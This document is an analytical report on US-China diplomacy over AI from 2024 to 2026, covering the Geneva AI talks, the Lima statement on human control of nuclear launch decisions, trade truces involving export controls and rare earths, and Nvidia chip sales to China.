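Before the talks, the US government said they would cover AI risk and safety. The Chinese agenda, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), added global governance and "other issues of respective concern", which left room to raise export controls. An American official tried to rule this out beforehand, saying in a Reuters report carried by TechCentral that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation" and that the US was not seeking joint research either.

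After the talks, each government published its own complaint and left out the other's, as the comparison in Keaten and Chan's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (2024) shows. The American version is the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The Chinese foreign ministry posted its version on social media, and the newsletter Geopolitechs translated it.

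| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | Each side explained its approach to safety and risk management | Each side explained its view of the risks, its rules and its use of AI for development |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and pressure" in AI |
| International rules | Build global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Give the United Nations the leading role |
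| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed at their summit |

Neither readout mentioned a limit, a test or an inspection. US officials may have proposed one of these in private, but no participant has said so, and the US readout seems to describe an exchange of views.

Two years later, four participants gave the Los Angeles Times a blunter account (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026), in which the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese side dismissed their worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blamed a mismatch between the delegations: the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. MacCarthy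 and Schonander (2026) gave much the same explanation in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

That explanation seems a little too simple, given who was on the Chinese delegation. It included officials from the internet regulator, which writes and enforces China's rules for chatbots, and from the science and industry ministries, which also work on AI. Perhaps those agencies sent officials without technical knowledge, or perhaps the foreign ministry did most of the talking. Published accounts of the mismatch come mainly from the American side.

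American officials also disagree about whether the Chinese indifference was real. Sullivan thought it was, saying that Chinese leaders were less preoccupied with AGI than Americans were and so found talk of misalignment and loss of control "a bit abstract". Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in Geneva, doubted that Beijing was uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its dangers, because Chinese technologists follow American AI closely. If Remler is right, the indifference may have been partly tactical, since Beijing could ask for something in return for discussing safety if it treated the issue as an American concern.

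### Why no second round followed

Sullivan went to Beijing in late August, and the two sides again described the outcome differently. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), they agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) mentioned only progress and next steps on AI safety and risk.

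The second round had not taken place when Biden left office in January 2025. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported in May 2026 that the governments had held no formal talks on AI risk since Geneva.

Export controls and Taiwan were both possible obstacles to further talks, but neither seems to have been enough to stop China from agreeing in August 2024 to a second round. Every export control was still in force at the time, and a week after Geneva the Singapore research school RSIS (2024) had predicted that the controls would remain a sore point in any further talks. In July, a month before the agreement, Beijing had broken off separate talks on nuclear risk, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

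The American election probably mattered more. It was less than six months away when the delegations met in Geneva, and Beijing had little reason to begin detailed work with an administration that might soon be gone. Sullivan said he urged President Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that the team took a "far more laissez-faire" view of AI and did not seem interested.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* explains why one change of president was enough to end the talks. Generalist diplomats and White House staff had run them, and no agency with technical knowledge of advanced models and authority over those models had a stake in continuing the talks. This is in some tension with the claim that the Americans brought the experts, though a delegation can include experts without a permanent office behind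 it.

### The two UN resolutions

The two countries cooperated more smoothly at the United Nations. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, with China among more than 120 co-sponsors. On 1 July it adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping developing countries build their AI capabilities.

Neither resolution was binding, and the American text covered only non-military AI. The Chinese text called for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, a phrase Beijing could quote against American chip controls. The United States co-sponsored it anyway and left the controls in place. Each government had shown that it would support the other's resolution when doing so required no policy change.

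### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, during an Asia-Pacific summit in Lima, Peru. According to the White House, both agreed on keeping "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". By the same account, they also agreed that both countries should weigh the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently and responsibly.

The sentence on nuclear weapons appears in a paragraph about AI, and both governments understood it to be about AI, although it does not mention AI itself. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a military could still use AI in almost everything that leads up to that decision. Some later reports wrongly claimed that the sentence kept AI out of nuclear command and control.

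This time the two governments' accounts of what they had agreed matched, and China's official summary repeated the point about human control. They disagreed over US technology controls. In his opening remarks, Xi said that a major country should not pursue a policy of "small yard, high fences", as MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported. The phrase was the Biden administration's own term for strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. The American readout said that Washington would keep taking "necessary actions" to stop its advanced technologies from being used against it.

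### What China had declined to say

The United States had sought such a promise from China for some time. At a conference on the Nonproliferation Treaty in 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's review of nuclear policy repeated the American commitment that October. The State Department then pressed China and Russia to match it, but neither did.

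China had another chance on 10 September 2024, at a summit in Seoul on military AI attended by nearly 100 countries. The summit adopted a non-binding document that closely followed the 2022 wording on nuclear weapons, but China did not sign it, as AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. Xi accepted the sentence in Lima two months later.

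When a reporter asked what had changed, Sullivan declined to speak for the Chinese but said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (American Presidency Project, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

After leaving office, Sullivan wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the statement had taken more than a year to negotiate. (A month later, in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026), he said it had taken "nearly a year".) He gave two reasons for the delay. Beijing was sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so a separate agreement with Washington would show a difference between China and Russia.

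It is less clear how the negotiators worked. The Japan Times reported that both delegations in Geneva had stressed a shared wish to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer. But Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* said that the Geneva talks were not thought to have covered decisions on nuclear weapons. Both reports could be right if the delegations mentioned the danger without discussing a text. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, refers in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* to a 2024 working group on nuclear command and control, but gives no details.

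The wording may partly explain why China changed its position. The 2022 commitment covered the information a leader receives and the execution of the order, whereas the Lima statement covered only the decision. Suppose an AI system analysed radar data, concluded that missiles were on their way and advised a president to launch. If the president gave the order without any human having checked the analysis, that would be compatible with the Lima statement but hard to reconcile with the 2022 commitment.

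The settings also differed. In Lima, Xi made a short statement as the equal of an American president. In Seoul, China would have been signing a long document shaped largely by American allies, and it may have objected to other parts of it. So in November China said something it had not been willing to say before, but it never accepted the broader promise Washington had asked for.

### What the statement cost

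The statement required no change in US nuclear policy. The United States had made a broader commitment of its own two years earlier. In October 2024, rules accompanying Biden's memorandum on AI had also barred US agencies from using AI in ways that removed human involvement from the president's nuclear decisions.

China had no known plan to let a computer decide on a nuclear launch, and Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of either country doing so. China also had a policy of not using nuclear weapons first, which reduces the need for a very fast response. The promise to keep humans in control of launches could constrain China more later, because a force with only minutes to respond to an attack has more reason to automate. The Pentagon had estimated that China had about 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, with much of the force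 at higher readiness.

The drawbacks for Beijing were mostly diplomatic. It had to take a position that Russia had resisted and discuss nuclear command with a rival, though it prefers to say as little as possible about its armed forces. CEPA's *China, the US and Averting Nuclear Gotterdammerung* describes the fact that such conversations took place as more surprising than their result.

The statement was not a treaty, and neither president signed anything. The text did not define human control or set consequences for a side that gave it up. It also had no provision for checking compliance, which would be very hard. Inspectors can count warheads, but they would need access to each country's most secret software and launch procedures to find out how much control a human really has over a launch.

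MacCarthy and Schonander also pointed out that neither country's decision to keep humans in control depended on the other's doing the same. Each had its own reasons, and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to say so. That is consistent with Sullivan's account of a long negotiation, because a government can find it difficult to say in public what it already does. But it means that neither country accepted a limit in exchange for the other's, so there was no safety bargain.

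### Whether it was worth having

The best argument for the statement is that a mistake with nuclear weapons could kill millions, so even a small reduction in the risk would justify a year of diplomacy. A bare statement could reduce the risk because Chinese officials who oppose automation can now quote Xi, and because each side has slightly less reason to fear that the other will automate first. Both effects are plausible, but there is no evidence of how large they are.

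Sullivan also defended it as a beginning. China had never before agreed to anything with the United States on AI and nuclear weapons, and he later called it "a breaking of the seal". Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (April 2025) describes the results of the bilateral talks as modest and the Lima statement as the most significant of them.

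The statement at least remained in use. In May 2026 Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, treated human control as an existing consensus. He proposed extending it to Britain, France and Russia and working out detailed rules for putting it into practice. He thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic, and the Lima statement had left open how much AI those systems could use. In November 2026 the two governments reportedly reached an understanding on the wider subject of AI in military decisions.

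Sceptics can point to the 2015 agreement between Xi and President Obama that neither government would knowingly support hackers stealing trade secrets to help its companies. Kimmel describes it as short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. The term "human control" in the 2024 statement is similarly open to interpretation.

The subject was also unusually easy to agree on. Kimmel asked seven former American officials with experience of talks with China to rate 12 possible topics for an AI dialogue. They gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks, and one was nuclear risk. This was a very small sample of people Kimmel knew professionally, and they answered after the agreement in Lima had shown that a deal was possible. Even so, their answers suggest that success on nuclear launch is weak evidence that the two countries could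 agree to limit training or allow inspections of data centres, where each side would have to give up something it wants.

The two governments therefore gave up little by making the statement, though it was probably still worth making. Because they gave up so little, it is weak evidence that a lead in AI produces concessions.

### Whether the lead or the chip controls helped

In late 2024 the US lead was probably seven to ten months, and Chinese leaders may have thought it was longer. There is little sign that the lead affected the Lima statement. Keeping a human in charge of a nuclear launch is equally sensible for both countries, whichever has the better models.

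In 2022, the United States publicly committed to keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions and asked for nothing in return. China therefore did not need to make a concession to get that promise, although one could argue that it wanted the promise because the US lead in AI gave it more to fear from AI in American nuclear forces.

China objected to the chip controls at every stage of the talks. Its delegation protested against them in Geneva. In August Wang told Sullivan to end the "suppression" of Chinese technology, and said countries should not deal with each other from a position of strength. Xi raised the controls again in Lima. Each time the Americans rejected the complaints. After the Lima meeting Sullivan told reporters that the administration would keep the controls until the end of its term and would urge the next one to do the same. On 2 December, 16 days after the meeting,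 the Commerce Department tightened them, adding about 140 Chinese-linked organisations to its restricted list and limiting sales of the fast memory used in AI chips.

Beijing clearly asked for relief, but whether it ever offered safety measures in return is less certain. Singer wrote in 2026 that a deal of "chips for safety", under which Washington would ease the controls in exchange for Chinese commitments, had been "rejected in 2024", but he did not say who had proposed it or in what form. Geopolitechs suspected at the time that China might be linking AI governance to the chip dispute. No participant has said that Xi made relief a condition of the nuclear statement. He received no relief, so if he did set that condition, he dropped it.

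The controls may have helped in one limited sense. If the Chinese delegation went to Geneva mainly to complain about them, the controls gave Beijing a reason to attend, but also a reason to talk about something other than the risks of AI.

The administration did not use the chip controls to bargain with China. China badly wanted the restricted chips, but the administration declared before the meeting that it would not trade them. This was consistent with the purpose of the controls, which Sullivan told PBS was to sustain America's advantage in computing power. He considered computing power the most important ingredient of progress in AI, and an official with that view would be reluctant to exchange chips for a Chinese promise that nobody could verify.

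The record of 2024 therefore cannot show that a lead in AI fails to win concessions, because Washington did not try to use its lead that way. It is evidence against the weaker claim that being behind would by itself make China take American safety concerns seriously. Being behind may even have made China take them less seriously. Sullivan said that the Chinese "naturally" regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap, and it would have been hard to persuade them otherwise while the United States was restricting their supply of chips.

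## The 2025 trade truces, technology controls and rare earths

The Trump administration bargained with technology controls, which its predecessor had refused to do. In 2025 it twice eased restrictions on what American companies could sell to China and got something in return. It asked for minerals, lower tariffs and farm purchases. Neither government put AI safety into any of that year's trade deals.

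China came to these talks with export controls of its own. On 3 December 2024, the day after the Biden administration tightened the chip rules, Beijing banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. The following spring, it restricted exports of other important metals.

### The Geneva tariff truce

In April 2025 President Trump raised his new tariff on Chinese goods in three steps, to 34%, 84% and 125%, on top of older duties. China matched each increase. On 4 April it also began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths, metals that manufacturers use in small amounts in powerful magnets and other products.

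In Geneva, the two governments backed down from their highest tariffs, almost exactly a year after their AI talks in the same city. Under the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), dated 12 May, each side agreed to withdraw 91 percentage points of its new tariffs, suspend another 24 for 90 days and keep the remaining 10. China also agreed to suspend or remove the "non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken against the United States since 2 April.

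The United States gave only tariff cuts in Geneva. Export controls were not under negotiation there, according to Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*, and the Geneva statement does not mention AI. The statement assigned further talks to trade and finance officials, with Vice Premier He Lifeng representing China and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer representing the United States.

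Within days each side accused the other of breaking the deal, according to American Global Strategies (2025), a consulting firm founded by former officials from Trump's first term. The Americans complained that China was still blocking licences for rare earths and magnets. But the joint statement did not name rare earths, and the April controls applied to exports to every country, so Beijing could argue that they were not a measure against the United States.

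### Chip-design software and the London understanding

In late May Washington responded by restricting sales of jet engine parts, ethane and chip-design software, which engineers use to lay out and check chips with billions of transistors. It also threatened to cancel Chinese students' visas. The Commerce Department's letter to Siemens, one of the few major suppliers of the software, was dated 23 May. Synopsys (2025), another supplier, received its letter on 29 May.

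Governments usually justify export controls on national security grounds, but the administration made little effort to do so here. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that China had played its "card", the magnets, and that the United States had needed to play one too. Greer said the aim was to get China to comply fully with the Geneva agreement.

Trump and Xi spoke by telephone on 5 June, and their negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June. The two sides published no joint text, so the terms come from officials' statements. According to CSIS's *London Calling*, China agreed to review rare earth licences faster. In return, the United States agreed to reverse its recent export controls and keep admitting Chinese students. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that China's commerce ministry confirmed the outline on 27 June without naming the goods on either side. On 2 July the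 Commerce Department told Synopsys that the restrictions it had been under for about five weeks were over. The next day the head of Siemens's software business announced in *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (Hemmelgarn, 2025) that sales to China had resumed.

No official mentioned AI safety in describing the London terms, although AI chips came close to being included. On the first day of the talks, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the United States would lift controls on certain semiconductors if China approved rare earth exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls* (2025). Bessent said there would be no "quid pro quo" on AI chips, as *China Curbs on Rare Earths for US Weapons Weaken Trump's Tariff Hand* reported. The two statements are compatible if Hassett meant less advanced chips.

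China also limited its concessions, offering American manufacturers six-month licences but only for non-military uses, the trade publication Mining Technology reported. According to Reuters sources cited in Stratfor's *U.S., China* (2025), the Chinese delegation made no commitment on the rare earths used in fighter jets and missiles, and appeared to want looser controls on advanced chips in exchange. If those sources were right, Beijing was using the Pentagon's pressing need for these materials to seek advanced chips. Washington did not agree to that exchange in London, though it agreed that summer to license sales of Nvidia's H20.

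### Why rare earth controls worked so fast

China dominates the production of rare earths and has a near-monopoly on refining them. It could use this as pressure without banning exports. Under a licensing system, officials can approve a carmaker's order and ignore a weapons maker's, or delay everyone's. Short licences keep up the pressure because each buyer has to reapply.

The magnets are cheap compared with the products that contain them, but a carmaker that cannot get a small magnet for an electric motor may be unable to finish the car. China can therefore do a lot of damage while giving up very little trade. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that by mid-June European trade officials and carmakers around the world were complaining about disrupted supplies.

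Chip controls take much longer to hurt. A Chinese laboratory can keep using the chips it already owns, and it may be able to smuggle in more or rent computing power abroad. The controls slow the growth of its computing power, which eventually makes its models worse than they would otherwise have been. This damage is much harder to see than an idle car factory. Washington could cut off chip-design software overnight, but designers need months or years to turn a design into a finished chip, so a five-week interruption probably did little lasting harm.

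Both kinds of control weaken as the other side finds substitutes. But new refineries, magnet factories and advanced chip factories all take years to build, and a government under pressure in May cannot wait that long. In a short negotiation, the control that does damage sooner therefore gives more bargaining power.

In the earlier bargaining example, a long American lead meant a deal could give China between 20 and 40 of the 100 at stake. Suppose China can also withhold rare earths for as long as the race lasts, and that doing so lowers the value of racing from 60 to 40 for the United States and from 20 to 15 for China. A deal could then give China anything between 15 and 60. The midpoint rises from 30 to 37.5, so China can expect a better deal even though the American lead is just as long.

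### The affiliates rule and China's reply

In August the two sides extended the Geneva tariff truce by another 90 days, to November, in the *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (White House, 2025). The truce covered tariffs and China's countermeasures but did not stop the United States from writing new export controls.

On 29 September the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a major new rule. The United States keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that suppliers generally need a licence to sell to. Before the rule, a listed company could set up a legally separate subsidiary, which the restrictions did not cover unless BIS listed it too. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) automatically extended the restrictions to any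 company at least half owned by listed ones. BIS added the stakes together, so the rule would cover a firm in which one listed company held 30% and another 25%.

BIS said the old approach allowed listed companies to obtain restricted goods through new subsidiaries, and was "not sufficient to adequately protect" national security. The rule mattered for the US lead in AI because it made it harder for listed Chinese technology companies to buy American products this way.

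China announced a much broader set of controls on 9 October. The most ambitious, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), applied to goods made outside China. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain magnets, parts containing them and materials for making chips if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1% of the item's value. A part worth $1,000 could therefore need a licence because it contained one dollar's worth of Chinese rare earths, even if a Japanese company made it and sold it to an American one.

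Beijing would generally refuse licences for military use. It would decide case by case on exports used to make or develop logic chips of 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, and AI with possible military uses. Geopolitechs noted that these categories were almost identical to those in the American controls on chips and AI. China also adopted the 50% ownership test, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) said mirrored the American rule.

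The notice threatened the supply chain that sustained the American lead. Chipmakers use some of the listed materials to deposit thin metal films on chips, and a Chinese official could now delay a licence for a factory that supplied Nvidia. Beijing published the notice only ten days after the affiliates rule. The rules were so detailed that officials had probably prepared at least part of the package beforehand and waited for an occasion to use it.

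Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff in response. He did not impose it, and negotiators reached a deal by the end of the month.

### The Busan truce

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Their trade teams had settled most of the terms in Kuala Lumpur a few days earlier. The table below draws on the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) of 1 November and on the account by China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM.

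| Subject | What the United States gave | What China gave |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Suspended the affiliates rule for a year | Suspended the controls of 9 October for a year |
| Tariffs | Cut its fentanyl tariff by 10 points and kept 24 points of its April tariff suspended for a year | Suspended its retaliatory tariffs, with 10% remaining |
| Shipping | Suspended measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding for a year | Suspended its countermeasures for a year |
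| Farm goods | Nothing specific | Promised to buy at least 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years |
| Fentanyl | The tariff cut above | Promised to stop shipping certain chemicals to North America |
| Chip companies | Nothing specific | Promised to end its investigations of American ones |
| AI safety | Nothing | Nothing |

The soybean figures come only from the American account. The accounts also differ on rare earths. The White House said China would issue general licences for American users of rare earths and several other minerals, and called this the "de facto removal" of all controls imposed since 2023. The Chinese ministry promised only to suspend the measures of 9 October. On 7 November it suspended six announcements, all dated 9 October, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry suspends some export control measures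 announced on Oct. 9* (2025). The licensing system of April 2025 stayed in place. The law firm Pillsbury reported that China had separately suspended its ban on selling gallium and germanium to the United States, with the suspension lasting until 27 November 2026.

The export control exchange was less even than it looks. The affiliates rule had been in force for six weeks when the suspension began on 10 November. Notice 61 already applied to some goods made in China, but its sections on foreign-made goods were not due to take effect until 1 December. The United States therefore stopped enforcing an existing rule, while China gave up controls that mostly had not yet taken effect.

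The value of the affiliates rule is hard to measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) estimated that the pause would spare exporters 245 licence applications. This small number understates the rule's effect, because many suppliers would drop a customer rather than apply for a licence they expected the government to refuse.

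### Which side had the leverage

On one reading of 2025, American technology controls gave Washington leverage, which it used to bargain over minerals, tariffs and soybeans. Lutnick has argued this most openly. In June 2025 he said the United States had imposed several measures "when those rare earths were not coming" and that people should expect it to lift them now that there was a deal. The order of events supports him, since China agreed to speed up the licences it had been holding up after the United States cut off software. Beijing's reported interest in exchanging military rare earths for advanced chips also suggests that it valued what Washington was withholding. So does McGuire's report that Chinese companies regarded the chip controls as their biggest constraint.

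If this reading is right, the United States could have asked for something on AI but chose to ask for other things. However, the June deal does not clearly support this reading. Washington believed China had already promised in Geneva to release the rare earths, so by its own account it made concessions twice to get the same thing. China also had reasons to relent that were unrelated to software. Its controls were hurting European customers, and a collapse of the truce would have brought back tariffs above 100%.

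On the other reading, China's hold on rare earths forced the United States to retreat. CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* treats the June agreement as a way to restore supplies the United States had lost, and the Reuters report on military rare earths described China's "chokehold" as a continuing threat even after the London talks. The strongest evidence is from the autumn, when the administration agreed to suspend the affiliates rule a month after BIS had declared it necessary for national security, without saying that the danger had passed. Bessent, the Treasury secretary running the trade talks, had apparently decided that other things mattered more than the rule. Lawyers at ArentFox Schiff pointed out that he announced the suspension in a television interview, and that the announcement did not come from BIS, which had written the rule.

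That was a Chinese success by the definition of leverage used here, because Washington gave up something it would otherwise have kept after refusing had become damaging. The United States got relief from the October controls in return, but it had not faced those controls in September, so on export controls it ended the year roughly where it had been before the affiliates rule.

China's leverage had limits too. The Busan deal did not cover the main American controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines, which date from 2022 and 2023. Beijing did not get them removed, even though it had objected to them for three years and had just threatened much of the world's industry. It did get Washington to halt one important expansion of the controls.

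The first reading fits June reasonably well, and the second fits October better. Neither has much to do with the American lead in AI models. The software controls worked because a few companies with American operations dominate chip-design software, and China's leverage came from its rare-earth refineries.

The 2025 deals showed that Washington would loosen technology controls in return for concessions, and that China could hurt the United States in response to new ones. Anyone who wanted to extend the American lead by steadily tightening the chip rules now had to expect retaliation that could stop production in American factories within weeks.

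### The extension to January 2027

The Busan suspensions were due to expire on 9 and 10 November 2026. Under the American order, the affiliates rule would then have returned automatically. In late September, as Xi arrived for a summit, Washington announced a two-month extension of the truce, according to IANS's *US, China extend trade truce to January 10 ahead of Trump-Xi meet* (2026). Bessent said the extension would give the two sides more time on economic questions.

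Both governments issued the formal orders in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the affiliates rule until 10 January 2027. China extended its pause on the newer rare earth controls to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It also continued to suspend 24 percentage points of its tariff, its special port fees and its measures against 11 American companies on a trade blacklist. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China had done the same for its April 2025 ban on selling those entities goods with both civilian and military uses. None of these measures concerned AI safety.

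The year-long truce was extended by only two months, and the two sides still had much to settle. After the September summit they had proposed reciprocal tariff cuts on $60 billion of goods, but had not completed the package by 9 November, according to The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026). American courts had also struck down the tariffs Trump imposed under emergency powers, and Washington said it would replace them under another law. China's tariff commission warned that it might adjust its own tariffs in response. The rulings weakened the American side of the 2025 bargain, since suspending a tariff is worth less to China if a court has already found that tariff illegal.

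On 15 November, six days after the extension orders appeared, the United States tightened its chip controls again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced restrictions on the use of advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, one of the gaps Anthropic had listed in May. The agency said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The Treasury, which led the trade talks, was therefore also deciding on chip controls, which would make it easier to exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other.

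The new rule counts against the strongest version of the second reading, because fear of another rare earth cutoff did not stop Washington from acting. That fear may still have influenced how far the rule went. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times a few days before the rule, reported that Chinese experts had urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage. After the leaders met in Shenzhen later that month, analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal among the main threats to the truce.

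The next opportunity to deal with the unresolved issues was the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. American planners had treated the summit largely as a setting for another meeting between Trump and Xi, according to *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026). The tariff package and the replacement tariffs were still unsettled in early December. The pauses on the affiliates rule and the newer rare earth controls were both due to end on 10 January, less than a month after the summit, and what would happen then was also undecided.

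## Nvidia chip sales as an inducement, 2025 and 2026

Chips were the most direct inducement the United States gained from its lead in AI, since it could offer them to China or withhold them. The Trump administration offered Nvidia's H20 in July 2025 and the much stronger H200 that December, each time arranging for the US government to take a share of the proceeds. Beijing then kept Chinese companies from buying most of the chips.

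### What the chips can do

The figures below are Nvidia's specifications, and the B200 represents the Blackwell generation. Computing speed is in trillions of operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common format for training models.

| Chip | Computing speed | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | Stopped sales in April 2025, cleared them again in July |
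| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | Opened sales to approved buyers from December 2025 |
| B200 | about 2,250 | about 8 | Refused sales throughout |

Training a model depends mainly on computing speed, while running a finished one depends more on how quickly the chip can fetch data from its memory. The H20 has 15% of the H200's computing speed but 83% of its memory speed, so it is useful for running a chatbot but poor for training one. The December offer of the H200 was therefore a much larger concession than the July offer of the H20, though the H200 computes a little under half as fast as the B200.

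### The H20

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which in practice stopped the sales. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, largely for chips it had made for Chinese customers. In July the company said the government had promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

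Officials explained the reversal in several ways. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Reuters that "we put that in the trade deal with the magnets". Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in Geneva and London, although during the London talks he had ruled out any quid pro quo on AI chips. Lutnick also told CNBC that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack", but keep the best ones for itself. Trump talked mostly about the money and described the H20 as obsolete.

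These aims conflict. A seller that wants customers to depend on it should supply them reliably, but Washington had just shown that it would suddenly cut off H20 sales and then restore them as part of a deal on another issue.

Beijing did not treat access to the H20 as a valuable concession. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, which the company denied, and officials then discouraged Chinese firms from buying it. The Financial Times reported that senior Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remark about addiction insulting. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter in which the restriction began. If H20 sales were part of what the US gave in exchange for the magnets, they were probably a small part, since China released magnets and then turned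 down most of the chips.

### The terms of the H200 sales

After meeting Xi in South Korea in October 2025, Trump said they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, but not Blackwell chips, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the United States would receive 25% of the proceeds. The Commerce Department changed its rules in January 2026 to let officials consider each application separately.

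The licences had unusually elaborate conditions, which The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* set out in May. Nvidia could send China no more than half the volume it sold in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to check each shipment, and buyers had to certify that they would not use the chips for military purposes. The chips, which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes for Nvidia, had to pass through the United States on their way to China so that the US government could collect its 25% as an import tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain this requirement.

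Trump said in his December announcement that Xi had "responded positively" and that the policy would help American workers, manufacturers and taxpayers. He did not name anything that China would do in return. Huang had lobbied for the change for months, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

None of these explanations for the H20 or H200 sales includes a request about AI safety. Officials may have made one in private, but the licence conditions covered only quantity, military use and payment. A Chinese company that trained a powerful model on H200s did not have to test it for dangerous abilities or let anyone inspect it. The US government was already willing to have a laboratory examine every shipment of chips, so it could at least have tried to add a rule to the licences about what companies built with them.

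Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed both AI guardrails and Nvidia's H200 chip at their May 2026 summit in Beijing, The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* reported, but in those remarks he did not make one depend on the other. Greer, the US trade representative, said there had been no discussion of chip export controls, according to CSIS. Both accounts can be right if the leaders discussed whether China would buy the chips but not US export controls. Greer said the decision on purchases was China's.

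The Next Web reported that five months after Trump offered China Nvidia's H200 chip, China's rare earth exports were still about 50% below their level before the restrictions.

### Why so few H200s reached China

In March 2026 Huang said Nvidia had American permission to supply many Chinese customers, had received their orders and was restarting production. According to The Star, the customers later told Nvidia they could not complete the purchases. Lutnick said in April that Beijing was not letting them buy. Trump said in May that China had not bought the chips "because they chose not to, they want to develop their own".

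By the May summit, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but no chips had arrived. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more companies were receiving licenses while deliveries remained negligible.

Beijing then began to let in small numbers of chips on its own terms. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited quantities for training models, but wanted them to use Chinese chips first for running models. It puts the likely total at fewer than 200,000 chips, roughly a quarter of the approximately 750,000 allowed by the American licences of May.

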